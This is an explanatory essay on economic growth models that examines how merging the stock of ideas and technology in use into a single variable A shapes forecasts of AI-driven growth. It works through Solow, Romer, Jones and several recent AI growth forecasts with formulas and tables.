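# Ideas and technology as one variable in growth models, and what this does to forecasts of AI-driven growth

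## What growth models mean by ideas and by technology

Growth theory tries to explain why output per person rises over decades and centuries. In the United States it has risen by around 2% a year for 150 years (Jones 2022, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). Much of the modern explanation is that people keep finding better ways of doing things, and that once someone has found one, everyone can use it. Economists usually model this as a single quantity, A, which stands for the ideas people have discovered, the technology firms produce with, and the knowledge researchers draw on when they look for something new.

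Ideas and technology can differ, since a laboratory can discover a method that no factory uses for thirty years. The stock of ideas, I, is everything discovered so far, whether or not anyone uses it in production. Technology in use, T, is the set of methods and machines that production employs. A is the single variable that stands for both. Merging them matters more now that economists ask how growth would change if AI systems did research, because many answer by raising research effort in the equation for A and calculating the effect on output.

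### Output and the residual

The usual starting point is a production function, an equation that gives an economy's output from its inputs:

Y = K^α (A·L)^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, vehicles) and L is labour. The exponent α is the percentage rise in output that follows a 1% rise in capital, and economists commonly set it at about a third. A multiplies labour, so if A doubles, each worker counts as two. With A fixed, doubling both capital and labour exactly doubles output.

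Statisticians can measure Y, K and L, at least roughly. They have no instrument for A. In the 1950s the economist Robert Solow got round this by computing technology's contribution as whatever remains after capital and labour have had their due. In growth rates, the production function becomes:

growth of Y = α × growth of K + (1−α) × growth of L + (1−α) × growth of A

Suppose output and capital both grow by 3% a year, labour grows by 1%, and α is a third. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of output growth and labour for two thirds of a point. The remaining 1.33 points are the Solow residual, better known as the growth of total factor productivity, or TFP. Dividing the residual by 1−α gives growth in A of 2% a year. In levels, TFP is Y divided by K^α L^(1−α), which equals A^(1−α). Because the exponent is constant, economists can easily convert between A and TFP, and they often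 use the terms interchangeably.

The residual includes the effect of anything that changes output without changing measured capital or labour. New ideas have this effect, and so does the movement of workers and capital to firms that use them better. Jones counts this decline in misallocation as one source of American growth since 1950. Better schooling also ends up in the residual if statisticians measure labour only by the number of workers. Measured A is therefore much closer to T than to I, though it is an imperfect measure of T too.

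Solow's model assumed that A came from outside the economy, without explaining how, and that every firm could use all of it for free. Romer (1993), in *Idea gaps and object gaps in economic development*, remarks that no one really believed this. Economists made the assumption for convenience and presumably expected to drop it in a second round of theorising. It lasted for decades because their mathematical tools for describing a whole economy required perfect competition, and ideas are incompatible with perfect competition.

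### Nonrivalry and increasing returns

The trouble comes from nonrivalry. A good is nonrival if any number of people can use it at once, and rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a truck or an hour of a surgeon's time.

The standard example is the disk drive in *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990). A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it then makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (The paper prints "2 trillion megabytes", which looks like a slip for bytes.) To double production, the firm builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. Now suppose 20,000 hours of engineering would have produced a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make. Doubling the design work, factories and workers would then raise output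 to 6 million megabytes a year, three times the original amount.

Economists call this increasing returns to scale. If X stands for all the rival inputs together and F for the production process, then:

F(A, 2X) = 2·F(A, X), but F(2A, 2X) > 2·F(A, X)

Jones (2004) points out in *Growth and Ideas* that Solow's production function, Y = K^α(AL)^(1−α), already has increasing returns to capital (K), labor (L) and technology (A) taken together. If α is one third, doubling all three multiplies output by about 3.2.

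In a perfectly competitive market, each input earns what its last unit adds to output. Under constant returns, those payments to factories and workers use up all the revenue, leaving nothing for the engineers who designed the drive. To pay the engineers, a firm has to charge more than the cost of production, and patents and trade secrets let it do so for a while.

Nonrivalry also explains why ideas can sustain growth in income per person when capital alone cannot. Giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but a spreadsheet program has to be written only once for all of them to use it. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the amount of capital per person.

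An idea is nonrival, but the things needed to use it may be rival. Copies of a blueprint are rival, and so is the person who understands it. In the 2004 chapter, Jones considers a chip design that a team of scientists must learn before a factory can use it, and notes that each scientist can work on only one project at a time. Putting the design to work in a second factory may therefore cost a good deal, even though the design itself costs nothing to reuse.

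### Romer's count of designs

Romer's 1990 paper made the search for ideas part of the model. Profit-seeking firms pay for research, which produces designs for new kinds of capital goods. The variable A becomes, in Romer's words, "a count of the number of designs".

It is not obvious how a count can multiply output. A stripped-down version of the model, without Romer's separate term for skilled labour, shows the step. Let each kind of machine contribute x^α to production, where x is the number of machines of that kind, and let output be L^(1−α) times the sum of these contributions. Because α is below one, each extra machine of a given kind adds less than the one before it, so an economy gains by spreading its capital over more kinds. If there are A kinds and capital divides evenly among them, each x equals K/A, and:

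Y = L^(1−α) · A · (K/A)^α = K^α (A·L)^(1−α)

This is Solow's equation again. The number of designs has turned into the multiplier on labour, with no conversion factor left over.

I and T are the same number in Romer's model because every design goes into production immediately and is never withdrawn. Manufacturers bid for each design once it exists, and the winner produces the machine straight away. New machines never displace old ones, which Romer concedes is unrealistic because it rules out obsolescence.

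The second half of the model is the idea production function, which gives new ideas from research effort and existing ideas. Writing R for research effort, which Romer measures as the human capital employed in research, and δ for a constant:

dA/dt = δ·R·A

The left side is the number of new designs per year. A appears on the right because researchers build on what others have found. An engineer today may have the same amount of schooling as one a century ago, but gets more done because many design problems have been solved since then. Romer says the crucial feature of the specification is that knowledge "enters into production in two distinct ways". A design lets a firm make a new good, and it also helps other researchers. A patent covers only the first use. The owner of a patent on a widget can stop others from making widgets, but a rival can still read the patent application and learn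 something that helps in designing a "wodget".

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δR. A constant number of researchers therefore produces a constant growth rate forever, and doubling their number doubles the rate. This strong claim depends entirely on the exponent on A being exactly one. Romer acknowledged this, describing unbounded growth as "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He made the assumption partly because it simplified the algebra and partly because he saw no evidence at the time that research opportunities were running out.

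### Jones's equation and the long-run growth rate

The evidence soon went against the exponent. Research effort had been rising for decades, so on Romer's equation growth should have accelerated, and it had not. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a more general form:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^φ

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the rate of discovery rises when more people do research at the same time. If two teams sometimes find the same thing, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of new ideas, and λ is below one. The exponent φ (phi) determines how the existing stock of ideas affects the search for new ones. When φ is above zero, earlier ideas help researchers find more than the last generation did, which Jones describes in the 2004 chapter as standing on the shoulders of their predecessors. Each discovery makes the next one harder if φ is below zero, and Jones compares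 this to fishing in a pond that started with 100 fish. Romer's equation is the special case where λ and φ both equal one.

The long-run growth rate follows in a few lines. Divide by A to get the growth rate:

g = δ·R^λ / A^(1−φ)

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same pace. If research effort grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1−φ)g. Setting them equal gives:

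g = λn / (1−φ)

As long as φ is below one, the growth rate of A moves towards this rate from either side. If A grows faster than this, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and growth slows. If A grows more slowly, growth speeds up. The long-run rate depends only on the growth of research effort and the two exponents. It does not depend on δ, so a one-time improvement in the efficiency of research does not change it. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research drives growth inside the model, but lasting growth needs ever more research.

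If λ = 1, φ = −2 and research effort grows at n = 3% a year, the formula gives 3% divided by 3, so A grows by 1% a year. This value of φ comes from aggregate American data, which Jones finds roughly consistent with it when λ = 1. He mostly writes the equation with β = 1 − φ, which is 3 here and is the rate at which proportional gains in A get harder as A rises. The table shows how much A's growth rate depends on φ, again with λ = 1 and n = 3%.

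| φ | β | Long-run growth of A | Rise in research effort for each doubling of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% a year | 1.4 times |
| 0 | 1 | 3% a year | 2 times |
| −2 | 3 | 1% a year | 8 times |

At φ = −2, if A grows at 1% a year, it doubles in about 70 years, and sustaining that growth rate then takes eight times the initial research effort. Research productivity, meaning the growth rate of A per unit of research effort, has fallen by seven eighths.

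Suppose, with the same numbers, that research effort doubles overnight and then goes on growing at 3%. Growth in A jumps from 1% to 2%, then drifts back to 1%. A formula in the 2022 review by Jones gives the extra growth a half-life of about 13.5 years. A ends up 26% higher than it would have been. If research effort instead stopped growing, growth in A would fade slowly, and after a century it would still be a quarter of a percent a year.

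In most of these models, growth in research effort eventually comes from population growth, because the share of people who do research cannot rise forever. AI matters to the theory mainly because it could remove that limit. Jones discusses how machines might augment or even replace human researchers, in which case R could grow much faster than population.

### Three jobs for one letter

A now has three roles in these equations: it is the number of discoveries, since dA/dt is the output of research; it multiplies labour in the production of goods; and it is an input to further research, through A^φ. One variable can fill all three roles only if a discovery helps producers and researchers as soon as someone makes it, and keeps helping both in fixed proportion.

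In the models' equations, a new idea helps further research and raises output as soon as it is discovered. With magnetic recording, these effects took decades to appear. The Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen patented a machine that recorded sound on steel wire in 1898, so a count of discoveries goes up in that year. Its value to research showed later, as other inventors worked on the method. In the 1920s Fritz Pfleumer, working in Germany, replaced the wire with a coated paper strip, the forerunner of magnetic tape. Home videocassette recorders, which Romer uses as an example of what private firms made of the academic study of electromagnetism, reached a mass market only in the 1970s. Part of the effect on output therefore came some three quarters of a century after the patent, and well after the invention had begun to contribute to further research.

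Ideas can differ in whether they mainly raise productivity or help further research, as well as in when they have each effect. In the 2004 chapter, Jones lists both Wal-Mart's business model and the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, as ideas that contributed to growth. The business model greatly raised retail productivity and presumably did little for anyone's research, while the method for copying DNA is mainly a laboratory tool. In a model with a single A, both ideas raise productivity and help further research.

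Growth economists know that people can fail to use an idea that exists, and Romer's 1993 paper is mostly about this problem. In his example, a writer has deleted the only copy of a 1,000-page manuscript and has never heard of the software that could recover it. He has a computer and knows how to use it, so all he lacks is an idea that other people already have. Romer argues that whole countries are in this position and that foreign firms can bring them the missing ideas.

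But this literature mostly concerns poor countries. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of the prize-winning work, divides growth research into two main branches, one on growth at the frontier and one on why some countries are so much richer than others. The second branch gives the fullest treatment of the gap between knowing and using. The simple models of frontier growth, which forecasters extend to AI, leave the gap out. This is defensible if the delay between discovery and use at the frontier is short or steady, but harder to defend when forecasting what follows a sudden burst of discovery.

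### Why economists kept one variable

Growth economists use "technology", "ideas" and "knowledge" for the same variable. In the 2019 review Jones introduces A as an index of "technology (e.g., the stock of knowledge or the number of ideas)", and a page later he calls it simply "knowledge". Romer's 1990 paper likewise describes A as an index of the level of technology before defining it as the count of designs. By 1993 Romer had come to prefer the word "idea", because he thought "technology" "invokes images of manufacturing", while most economic activity takes place outside factories. He wanted a word that also covered packaging, inventory control and worker motivation, and he observed that supplying potato chips involves as many subtle ideas as making computer chips. The new word covered more things but still did not separate discovery from use, since he described the ideas on his list as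 ones "used in the creation of economic value".

Economists had a practical reason to treat ideas and technology as one variable. Ideas are easy to count in a model, where each design is one unit and all designs are equally useful, but real ideas have no such unit. The transistor and a slightly better bottle cap might each be one patent, and much of what Romer had in mind, such as a better way to run a warehouse, is never patented. TFP avoids this problem because it weights each idea by its effect on output, and economists can compute it from national accounts for many countries and decades. When Jones plots the growth of A against research effort, he uses TFP growth to measure the growth of A, "since we do not observe ideas directly in comparable units".

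Using one variable also keeps the mathematics manageable. A model that separates I and T needs another equation for how ideas become technology, and economists would have to estimate its parameters without being able to observe I. If T keeps pace with I in the long run, the extra equation changes little about long-run growth, so one variable was usually good enough for the questions economists were asking in the 1990s.

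Estimates based on TFP combine how hard ideas are to find, how much each adds to output, and how quickly firms adopt them. An idea that nobody uses in production yet has a weight of zero in TFP, however much it has already helped other researchers. The φ of −2 in the worked example is also estimated from productivity data. Ideas becoming much harder to find would produce that value, but so would each idea adding less to output or firms adopting ideas more slowly, even if researchers found them about as easily as before.

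## How forecasts of AI-driven growth rely on the single variable

Most forecasts of AI-driven growth start from the equation dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^φ and add machines to research effort, R, so that it can grow with the economy instead of with population. Forecasters disagree about how far machines will take over research and production. They also use A to mean different things, often without saying so. Some of their conclusions, but not all, depend on ideas and technology being the same quantity.

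### Automating tasks

Much of this work builds on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They treat AI as the latest stage of automation. Production requires many tasks, and automation moves some of them from people to machines. The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When this elasticity is below one, even an infinite amount of one task leaves output finite, because the other tasks limit it.

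The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised September 2025) gives a simple version of the model. If machines do a share b of the tasks and capital is plentiful, workers concentrate on the remaining 1−b, and the multiplier on labour is (1−b)^(−1/(1−ε)). With ε at 0.3, halving the number of tasks left to people makes each worker count for about 2.7 times as much. If a constant fraction of the remaining tasks moves to machines each year, output grows at a steady rate, so a long history of automation is compatible with steady growth.

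In Solow's equation, the multiplier on labour was A. Here the multiplier rises even though no machine or worker gets better at any task. It measures technology in use, so it would not change if someone invented a machine that nobody installed.

The feedback is stronger when machines also do research. The growth rate of A is still g = δ·R^λ/A^β, but suppose capital can replace researchers. Over the long run the capital stock grows with output, and output is proportional to A·L. If research gets a constant share of the capital, research effort is proportional to A·L as well. With L constant:

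g ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates when λ exceeds β and slows when λ is smaller. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 41%. Starting from 2% a year, A would reach infinity after 100 years, which is best read as growth that keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it. With β = 3, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate to a quarter, so research machines cannot sustain growth by themselves.

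A stands for two things in this calculation. In the numerator it is technology in use, because only methods that firms employ raise output and so pay for more research machines. In the denominator it is the stock of ideas, because past discoveries make the next one harder. Subtracting β from λ requires technology in use and the stock of ideas to be the same number. If discoveries took twenty years to reach production, a burst of AI research would exhaust the easier discoveries immediately, but the extra output to pay for more machines would come two decades later. Growth might still accelerate eventually, but the delay would largely determine when.

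Machines need not take over research completely for this to happen. Aghion and his co-authors also consider the case where ε equals one, in which a partly automated economy can still have accelerating growth. Let ξ be the percentage rise in the rate of discovery that follows a 1% rise in research capital. As Trammell and Korinek present it, growth accelerates if:

ξ / (1−α) > β

With α at a third, this seems to make acceleration easier by a factor of 1.5, but only because A is defined differently. Here A multiplies all output, whereas in Solow's equation it multiplied only labour. Converting to the labour version multiplies β by 1−α, and the condition becomes ξ > β. A forecaster who takes β from a study that uses one definition and puts it into a formula that uses the other will get the threshold wrong by a factor of 1.5.

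The 2019 paper also includes a model in which AI in research lowers growth. Innovation in this model takes two stages, and AI speeds up only one. Faster progress at that stage shortens the monopoly a firm earns by succeeding at the other, so firms invest less in the other stage and growth falls on balance.

### Davidson's feedback loop

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses the same feedback in a forecast for the rest of the century. Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to judge how far off transformative AI was. He defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year.

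The case for taking forecasts of AI-driven growth seriously starts with long-run data. Growth of world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. Davidson explains the acceleration by a loop: more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people found more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, because people in the richest economies began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Growth in output per person in those economies then settled at about 2% a year. AI that could replace human workers in production and research would restore the loop, because extra output would buy more AI systems, which would find more ideas.

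Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation is plausible too, because slower population growth means slower growth in the number of researchers. He is right not to rely too heavily on the historical curve. One version, which his colleague David Roodman fitted to the data, reaches infinity in 2047, and the figures for early periods are much less reliable than those for the last 150 years. The expert survey that Davidson cites suggests that explosive growth is unlikely. Every respondent thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average to 2100. But the survey primed them with twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention AI.

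Davidson uses "ideas" and "technology" interchangeably. He describes semi-endogenous models as ones in which ideas are getting harder to find, then defines this more precisely as each further 1% increase in *technology* requiring more research effort. His loop likewise runs directly from ideas to output. This hardly matters for the years before 1880, because a delay of some decades between discovery and use is short compared with thousands of years of history. But the same delay could take up a large part of the period covered by a forecast for 2100.

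### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek's review examines the automation of production and of research separately before combining them. Suppose first that machines can do everything in production, including building more machines. Output is then A·K plus whatever people add, and A takes on another meaning, which is how much new machinery a unit of machinery can produce in a year. If A is 0.5 and the economy reinvests 40% of its output, the stock of machines, K, grows by 20% a year, less depreciation. This growth needs no new ideas, because A is fixed. If A also rises, the growth rate keeps rising.

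Land and other natural resources might slow AI-driven growth. Trammell and Korinek put these resources' share of income below 5%. If the share stays at 5%, output grows 20 times as fast as the technology variable A in the long run, compared with about 1.5 times as fast when capital's share is a third. Growth could therefore still accelerate enormously despite this constraint.

These conclusions do not depend on treating ideas and technology as one variable. They concern machines that firms have built and put to work, so a laboratory's discovery of how to build one does not count until someone builds it. They assume that the robots exist in large numbers.

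Automating research alone gives a weaker result. Trammell and Korinek take λ/β to be about one third, based on aggregate American data, although estimates for some industries, such as semiconductors, are far higher. At one third, the condition λ > β fails by a wide margin. If population grows at n a year, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of A from n/3 to n/2. With 1% population growth, A would grow at 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

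There could still be a large, temporary burst of growth. If AI software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as the world has human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. With λ = 1 and β = 3, a tenfold rise in research effort initially makes A grow ten times as fast, and eventually leaves A about 2.2 times as high as it would have been. A thousandfold rise would leave it ten times as high. Gains on this scale would transform living standards if they reached production, even though growth would eventually slow again.

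AI might also change λ and β. Human researchers communicate slowly, whereas a large AI system can share information internally, so doubling its size may waste less effort than doubling a human team. A laboratory can also copy its best AI researcher, while a country that doubles its number of scientists has to recruit less able ones. However, Trammell and Korinek note that research may need information that only economic activity generates, such as what engineers learn from running a factory. Discovery would then depend partly on technology being used, and virtual researchers would eventually have to wait for the economy to catch up.

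In their 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but they did not think high confidence was warranted. The objections they could not settle included bottlenecks in production, which later work tries to quantify.

### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

The most detailed forecast of AI-driven growth is in *Past Automation and Future A.I* by Jones and Tonetti (2026). They estimate how much automation has contributed to American growth since 1950 and use the estimates to project future growth. The March 2026 version still carries a warning that the numbers may change.

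Output in their model depends on a fixed list of tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. They call such tasks weak links, because output can never exceed what the scarcest one allows. Their best example is computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their budgets on it as it got cheaper.

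**The historical accounting.** TFP in private business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti split this into an improvement common to all tasks and an extra gain on the tasks that machines do:

TFP growth = common improvement + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

Machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks each year than people improve at theirs. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks had moved to machines. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and assess how much of each task machines did in each decade. In private business, machines' share of tasks rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

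Having fewer tasks to cover would by itself raise the multiplier on labour by 1.7% divided by 1−ε, or about 2.4% a year. The multiplier grew by only 2.3% a year, so the common improvement was at most −0.1% a year. TFP growth must therefore have come from machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

Firms automate a task when machines and workers cost the same, so the switch does not raise productivity immediately. Productivity rises afterwards, as the task starts to improve at the pace of machines. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had kept getting better at the tasks they already did, the United States would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth.

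This estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation proceeded at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on machines' lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The estimate also depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.1, the lost growth is 57% of the total, and at 0.5 it is 134%, which would mean that productivity fell. That growth needed machines to spread to new tasks seems sound, but the 87% figure is much less certain.

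**Infinitely productive machines.** Before turning to projections, Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If s is the share of income that those tasks earn, output rises by the factor:

(1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. Infinite software would raise output by 2% if ε were 0.5, and by less than 1% at the paper's value of 0.3. Cognitive work earns perhaps a third of income, and an infinite amount of it would raise output by about 19% at 0.3 (the paper gives 18%). Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarizes a later article by Jones, also reports a 19% gain, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result when ε is 0.2.

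The calculation leaves out research. An unlimited supply of cognitive work would include an unlimited supply of scientists, who would look for ways to improve the other tasks. The calculation therefore doesn't establish 19% as a ceiling on what such AI could do, and Jones and Tonetti offer it only as a preliminary exercise before the full model.

The full model adds an idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3. It treats the stock of ideas, Q, as separate from the productivity of machines. A 1% rise in Q raises people's productivity at each of their tasks by 0.5%. It raises machines' productivity by 4.1% if the model is set to match the record of private business as a whole, or by 10% if it is set to match the computer industry. Research uses ordinary output, so machines take over research at the same pace as the rest of the economy.

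Let θ be the percentage improvement in machines and s capital's long-run share of income, about 0.36. Whether growth explodes depends on one number:

Φ = (λ/β) × (0.5 + θ·s/(1−s))

Above one, growth explodes even with a constant population. Below one, it settles at a steady rate.

| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
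| θ | 4.1 | 10 |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth of income per person | 2% at first, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at first, above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

With private-business values, growth eventually approaches 19% a year, but so slowly that this limit has almost no effect on growth this century. It also makes no visible difference for 75 years whether people always remain necessary for 3% of tasks or machines eventually do everything. Weak links slow growth in the computer case too. Income reaches infinity after about 23 years in a simple formula without them, but takes about 40 years in the full model.

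In the simple model, λ = 1 and β = 3 ruled out an explosion. Here the same values permit one, because a 1% addition to the stock of ideas can make machines 10% better. Whether growth explodes therefore depends as much on how much technology an idea yields as on how hard the idea is to find. A model with a single A cannot show this, because it assumes that 1% more ideas always means 1% better technology.

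Jones and Tonetti only partly separate ideas from technology. Their β comes from work that measured A by productivity, and they set the growth of Q at 1% a year without counting discoveries. In their model, new ideas immediately improve machines by the same proportion at every task. Firms must accumulate capital, and they automate a task only once a machine is cheaper than a worker. But the model has no stage for developing or testing inventions, and firms learn of them without delay.

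The forecasts have changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti put output in 2060 at 19% above trend in their January 2026 version and 13% above trend in March. Jones's slides for a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show the slow path rising from 2.0% to 3.0% and a faster path, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaching 13%. The slow path has changed little, but the fast path is more sensitive, as one would expect when growth feeds on itself.

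Critics of the projections mostly dispute how long people will remain the weak link, and Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this question. In the July 2026 blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Bayesian Investor accepts the model's structure but assumes that robots will match typical human workers around 2030, whereas the slow calibration implies the 2040s or later. Once machines do all the necessary work, the low elasticity no longer ties output to slow-improving people. Jones and Tonetti's data cannot settle the disagreement, because the series end between 2017 and 2023 and cover automation by machines that each did a narrow job. Their fast calibration departs from the past only in assuming that everything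 improves like computers, and it does not set an upper limit on what general-purpose robots could do.

### Vollrath on productivity and output

All these forecasts assume that a large rise in A produces a large rise in output. The growth economist Dietrich Vollrath, who reviewed Davidson's report, doubted this because he expected people to use much of the gain for something other than producing more. He still thought AI in research was the best argument for explosive growth. If the number of AI researchers grew by 20% a year, instead of the 2% possible for human researchers, productivity might grow ten times as fast, even with ideas getting harder to find.

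People could respond to higher productivity by working less. Suppose productivity rises by 30% a year and a third of this reaches wages. Wages then double about every seven years, and someone who starts work at 21 earns four times as much by 35. Many people would then retire early or work 15 hours a week. If the supply of labour and capital fell about as fast as productivity rose, output would not grow, however well off people were.

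Spending would also shift towards products that improve slowly. Suppose productivity grows by 50% a year in one product and 10% in another, and people want some of both. The fast-improving product gets cheaper, and people who already have enough of it spend the savings on the other. When spending is split equally, average productivity growth is 30%. Once the fast-improving product takes only a tenth of spending, the average is 14%, and it keeps falling towards 10%. This is the arithmetic of weak links applied to consumption. Rich countries have gone through this shift with manufacturing. As refrigerators became cheap, people spent the savings on holidays and surgery rather than on more refrigerators.

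Vollrath put the probability of explosive growth in output at about 0%, even if AI could replace people in every task. He put the probability of explosive growth in productivity at about 20%.

Davidson replied that average world income is about a sixth of the American level, so output could rise sixfold before the world reached the standard of living Americans already have. Some people also live on 10 to 1,000 times the American average. Countries competing for military power might keep buying more of what AI makes cheap, and people might want vast numbers of AI systems for medical research. Shorter working hours would not reduce output if machines did the work.

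Vollrath agreed that poor countries' demand could postpone the slowdown, perhaps by a century, and that people may never tire of better health. He was less persuaded by the example of the very rich, who invest most of their income and spend much of the rest on things like hand-made suits, which appeal partly because they take so much labour to make. He also thought machines would probably do all the work eventually, but added that people might then choose to own fewer machines instead of accumulating more.

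Later in the exchange, Vollrath allowed that productivity might rise 100-fold or 1,000-fold before demand halted the rise. At 30% a year, a 100-fold rise takes about 18 years. That leaves room for a long period of explosive growth, so giving such growth a probability of 0% fits poorly unless people cut back their work and investment almost as fast as productivity rises. His objections are strong reasons to expect output to grow more slowly than productivity (A), but weaker reasons to rule out 30% growth for a decade or two, particularly while most of the world is poor.

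### The models compared

The table shows what A, or the variable that replaces it, stands for in each model. Davidson, with Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, has since extended the acceleration condition to cover hardware and software as separate technologies, which a single A cannot represent.

| Model | What A stands for | Result for growth | Link between ideas and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion, Jones and Jones, production tasks | Technology in use: how far automation has spread | Steady if a constant fraction of remaining tasks moves to machines each year | None needed |
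| Aghion, Jones and Jones, research tasks | Ideas and technology together | Can accelerate with research only partly automated | Every idea raises output at once |
| Davidson | Ideas and technology together | Above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible | Every idea raises output at once |
| Trammell and Korinek, production automated | Technology in use: how much machinery a machine can produce | Rapid even with A fixed | None needed |
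| Trammell and Korinek, research automated | Ideas and technology together | Accelerates if λ > β; otherwise a temporary burst | Every idea raises output at once |
| Jones and Tonetti | Ideas (Q), with machine productivity separate | 2.5% by 2075, or nearly 10% by 2040 | Ideas improve machines at once, in a fixed proportion |

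## The case that one variable is enough

The best defence of using a single variable, A, is that it already includes how much technology each idea yields, though Jones and Tonetti's forecasts seem to show that it leaves this out. Ideas have no natural unit, so economists can measure them by their effect on productivity. If technology depends on the stock of ideas in a fixed way, one equation for technology gives the same forecasts as separate equations for ideas and technology.

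### Measuring ideas by their effect on productivity

Start with two variables. Researchers add to the stock of ideas, I, according to Jones's equation, and technology is a power of that stock:

dI/dt = δ·R^λ·I^φ

A = I^σ

The exponent σ (sigma) is the percentage rise in technology that follows a 1% rise in the stock of ideas. It also means that A grows σ times as fast as I:

growth of A = σ·δ·R^λ·I^(φ−1)

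The right side still contains I. But if A = I^σ, then I = A^(1/σ), and substituting this gives:

growth of A = σ·δ·R^λ·A^(−β), where β = (1−φ)/σ

This has the same form as the one-variable model. The σ at the front only changes the constant, and the other σ is now part of β.

Suppose λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, so that past discoveries help researchers make new ones. If σ is also 0.5, β is 1. Doubling A takes four times as many ideas, and keeping the same growth rate afterwards takes twice the research effort. If σ is 0.1, β is 5. Doubling A then takes 1,024 times as many ideas, and keeping the same growth rate takes 32 times the research effort. Researchers find ideas equally easily in both cases, but an economist who saw only productivity would conclude that discovery was getting harder much faster in the second case.

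Conversely, many combinations of φ and σ produce the same β. Each row of this table gives β = 3, with λ = 1 and research effort growing at 3% a year.

| φ | σ | Growth of the stock of ideas | Growth of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 1% a year | 1% a year |
| 0 | 1/3 | 3% a year | 1% a year |
| 0.5 | 1/6 | 6% a year | 1% a year |
| 0.9 | 1/30 | 30% a year | 1% a year |

Data on productivity and research effort are not enough to distinguish these rows. The simplest estimate in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) divides the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research effort, which gives λ/β in steady growth. When A is TFP, the result is σλ/(1−φ), which already includes σ. A forecaster who only wants to predict A therefore doesn't need to separate σ from λ/(1−φ).

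The table also shows that the sign of φ depends on the unit. The first and third rows describe the same history of productivity, but each discovery makes the next one harder in the first row and easier in the third.

Jones and Tonetti's model allows the same change of unit. If they had chosen a unit in which their stock of ideas, Q, grew at 2% a year instead of 1%, β would be 1.5 instead of 3, and each 1% rise in Q would improve machines by about 2% instead of 4.1%. Every other effect of Q on productivity would also halve, and Φ, the number that determines whether growth explodes, would stay at 0.95. Jones and Tonetti need two technologies because machines improve faster than people, but both are fixed powers of Q.

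Readers of Jones's 2022 review can easily count σ twice. Jones writes output as A^σ times labour, which makes long-run growth of income per person λσn/β. He then estimates β at about 3 by treating TFP growth as the growth of A. But TFP in that equation is A^σ, so 3 is an estimate of β/σ. This makes no difference if σ is 1. If σ is a third and research effort grows at 3% a year, using 3 for β in the formula gives growth of 0.33% a year, while the data behind the estimate imply 1%.

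Productivity is an imperfect measure of ideas. TFP falls in some years, although nobody thinks the stock of ideas has shrunk. Economists also have to infer TFP from a model, and Erdil and colleagues point out that the estimate changes with the model. Two estimates of Chinese TFP growth after 1978 differ by more than 3 percentage points a year, largely because they start from different figures for Chinese output. The data are better in the United States, but even there, Jones attributes 0.3 percentage points of the 1.3% annual TFP growth since the 1950s to better allocation of workers in his lecture slides *How I Work and Other Random Points* (2023). Excluding that part lowers the estimate of λ/β by about a quarter.

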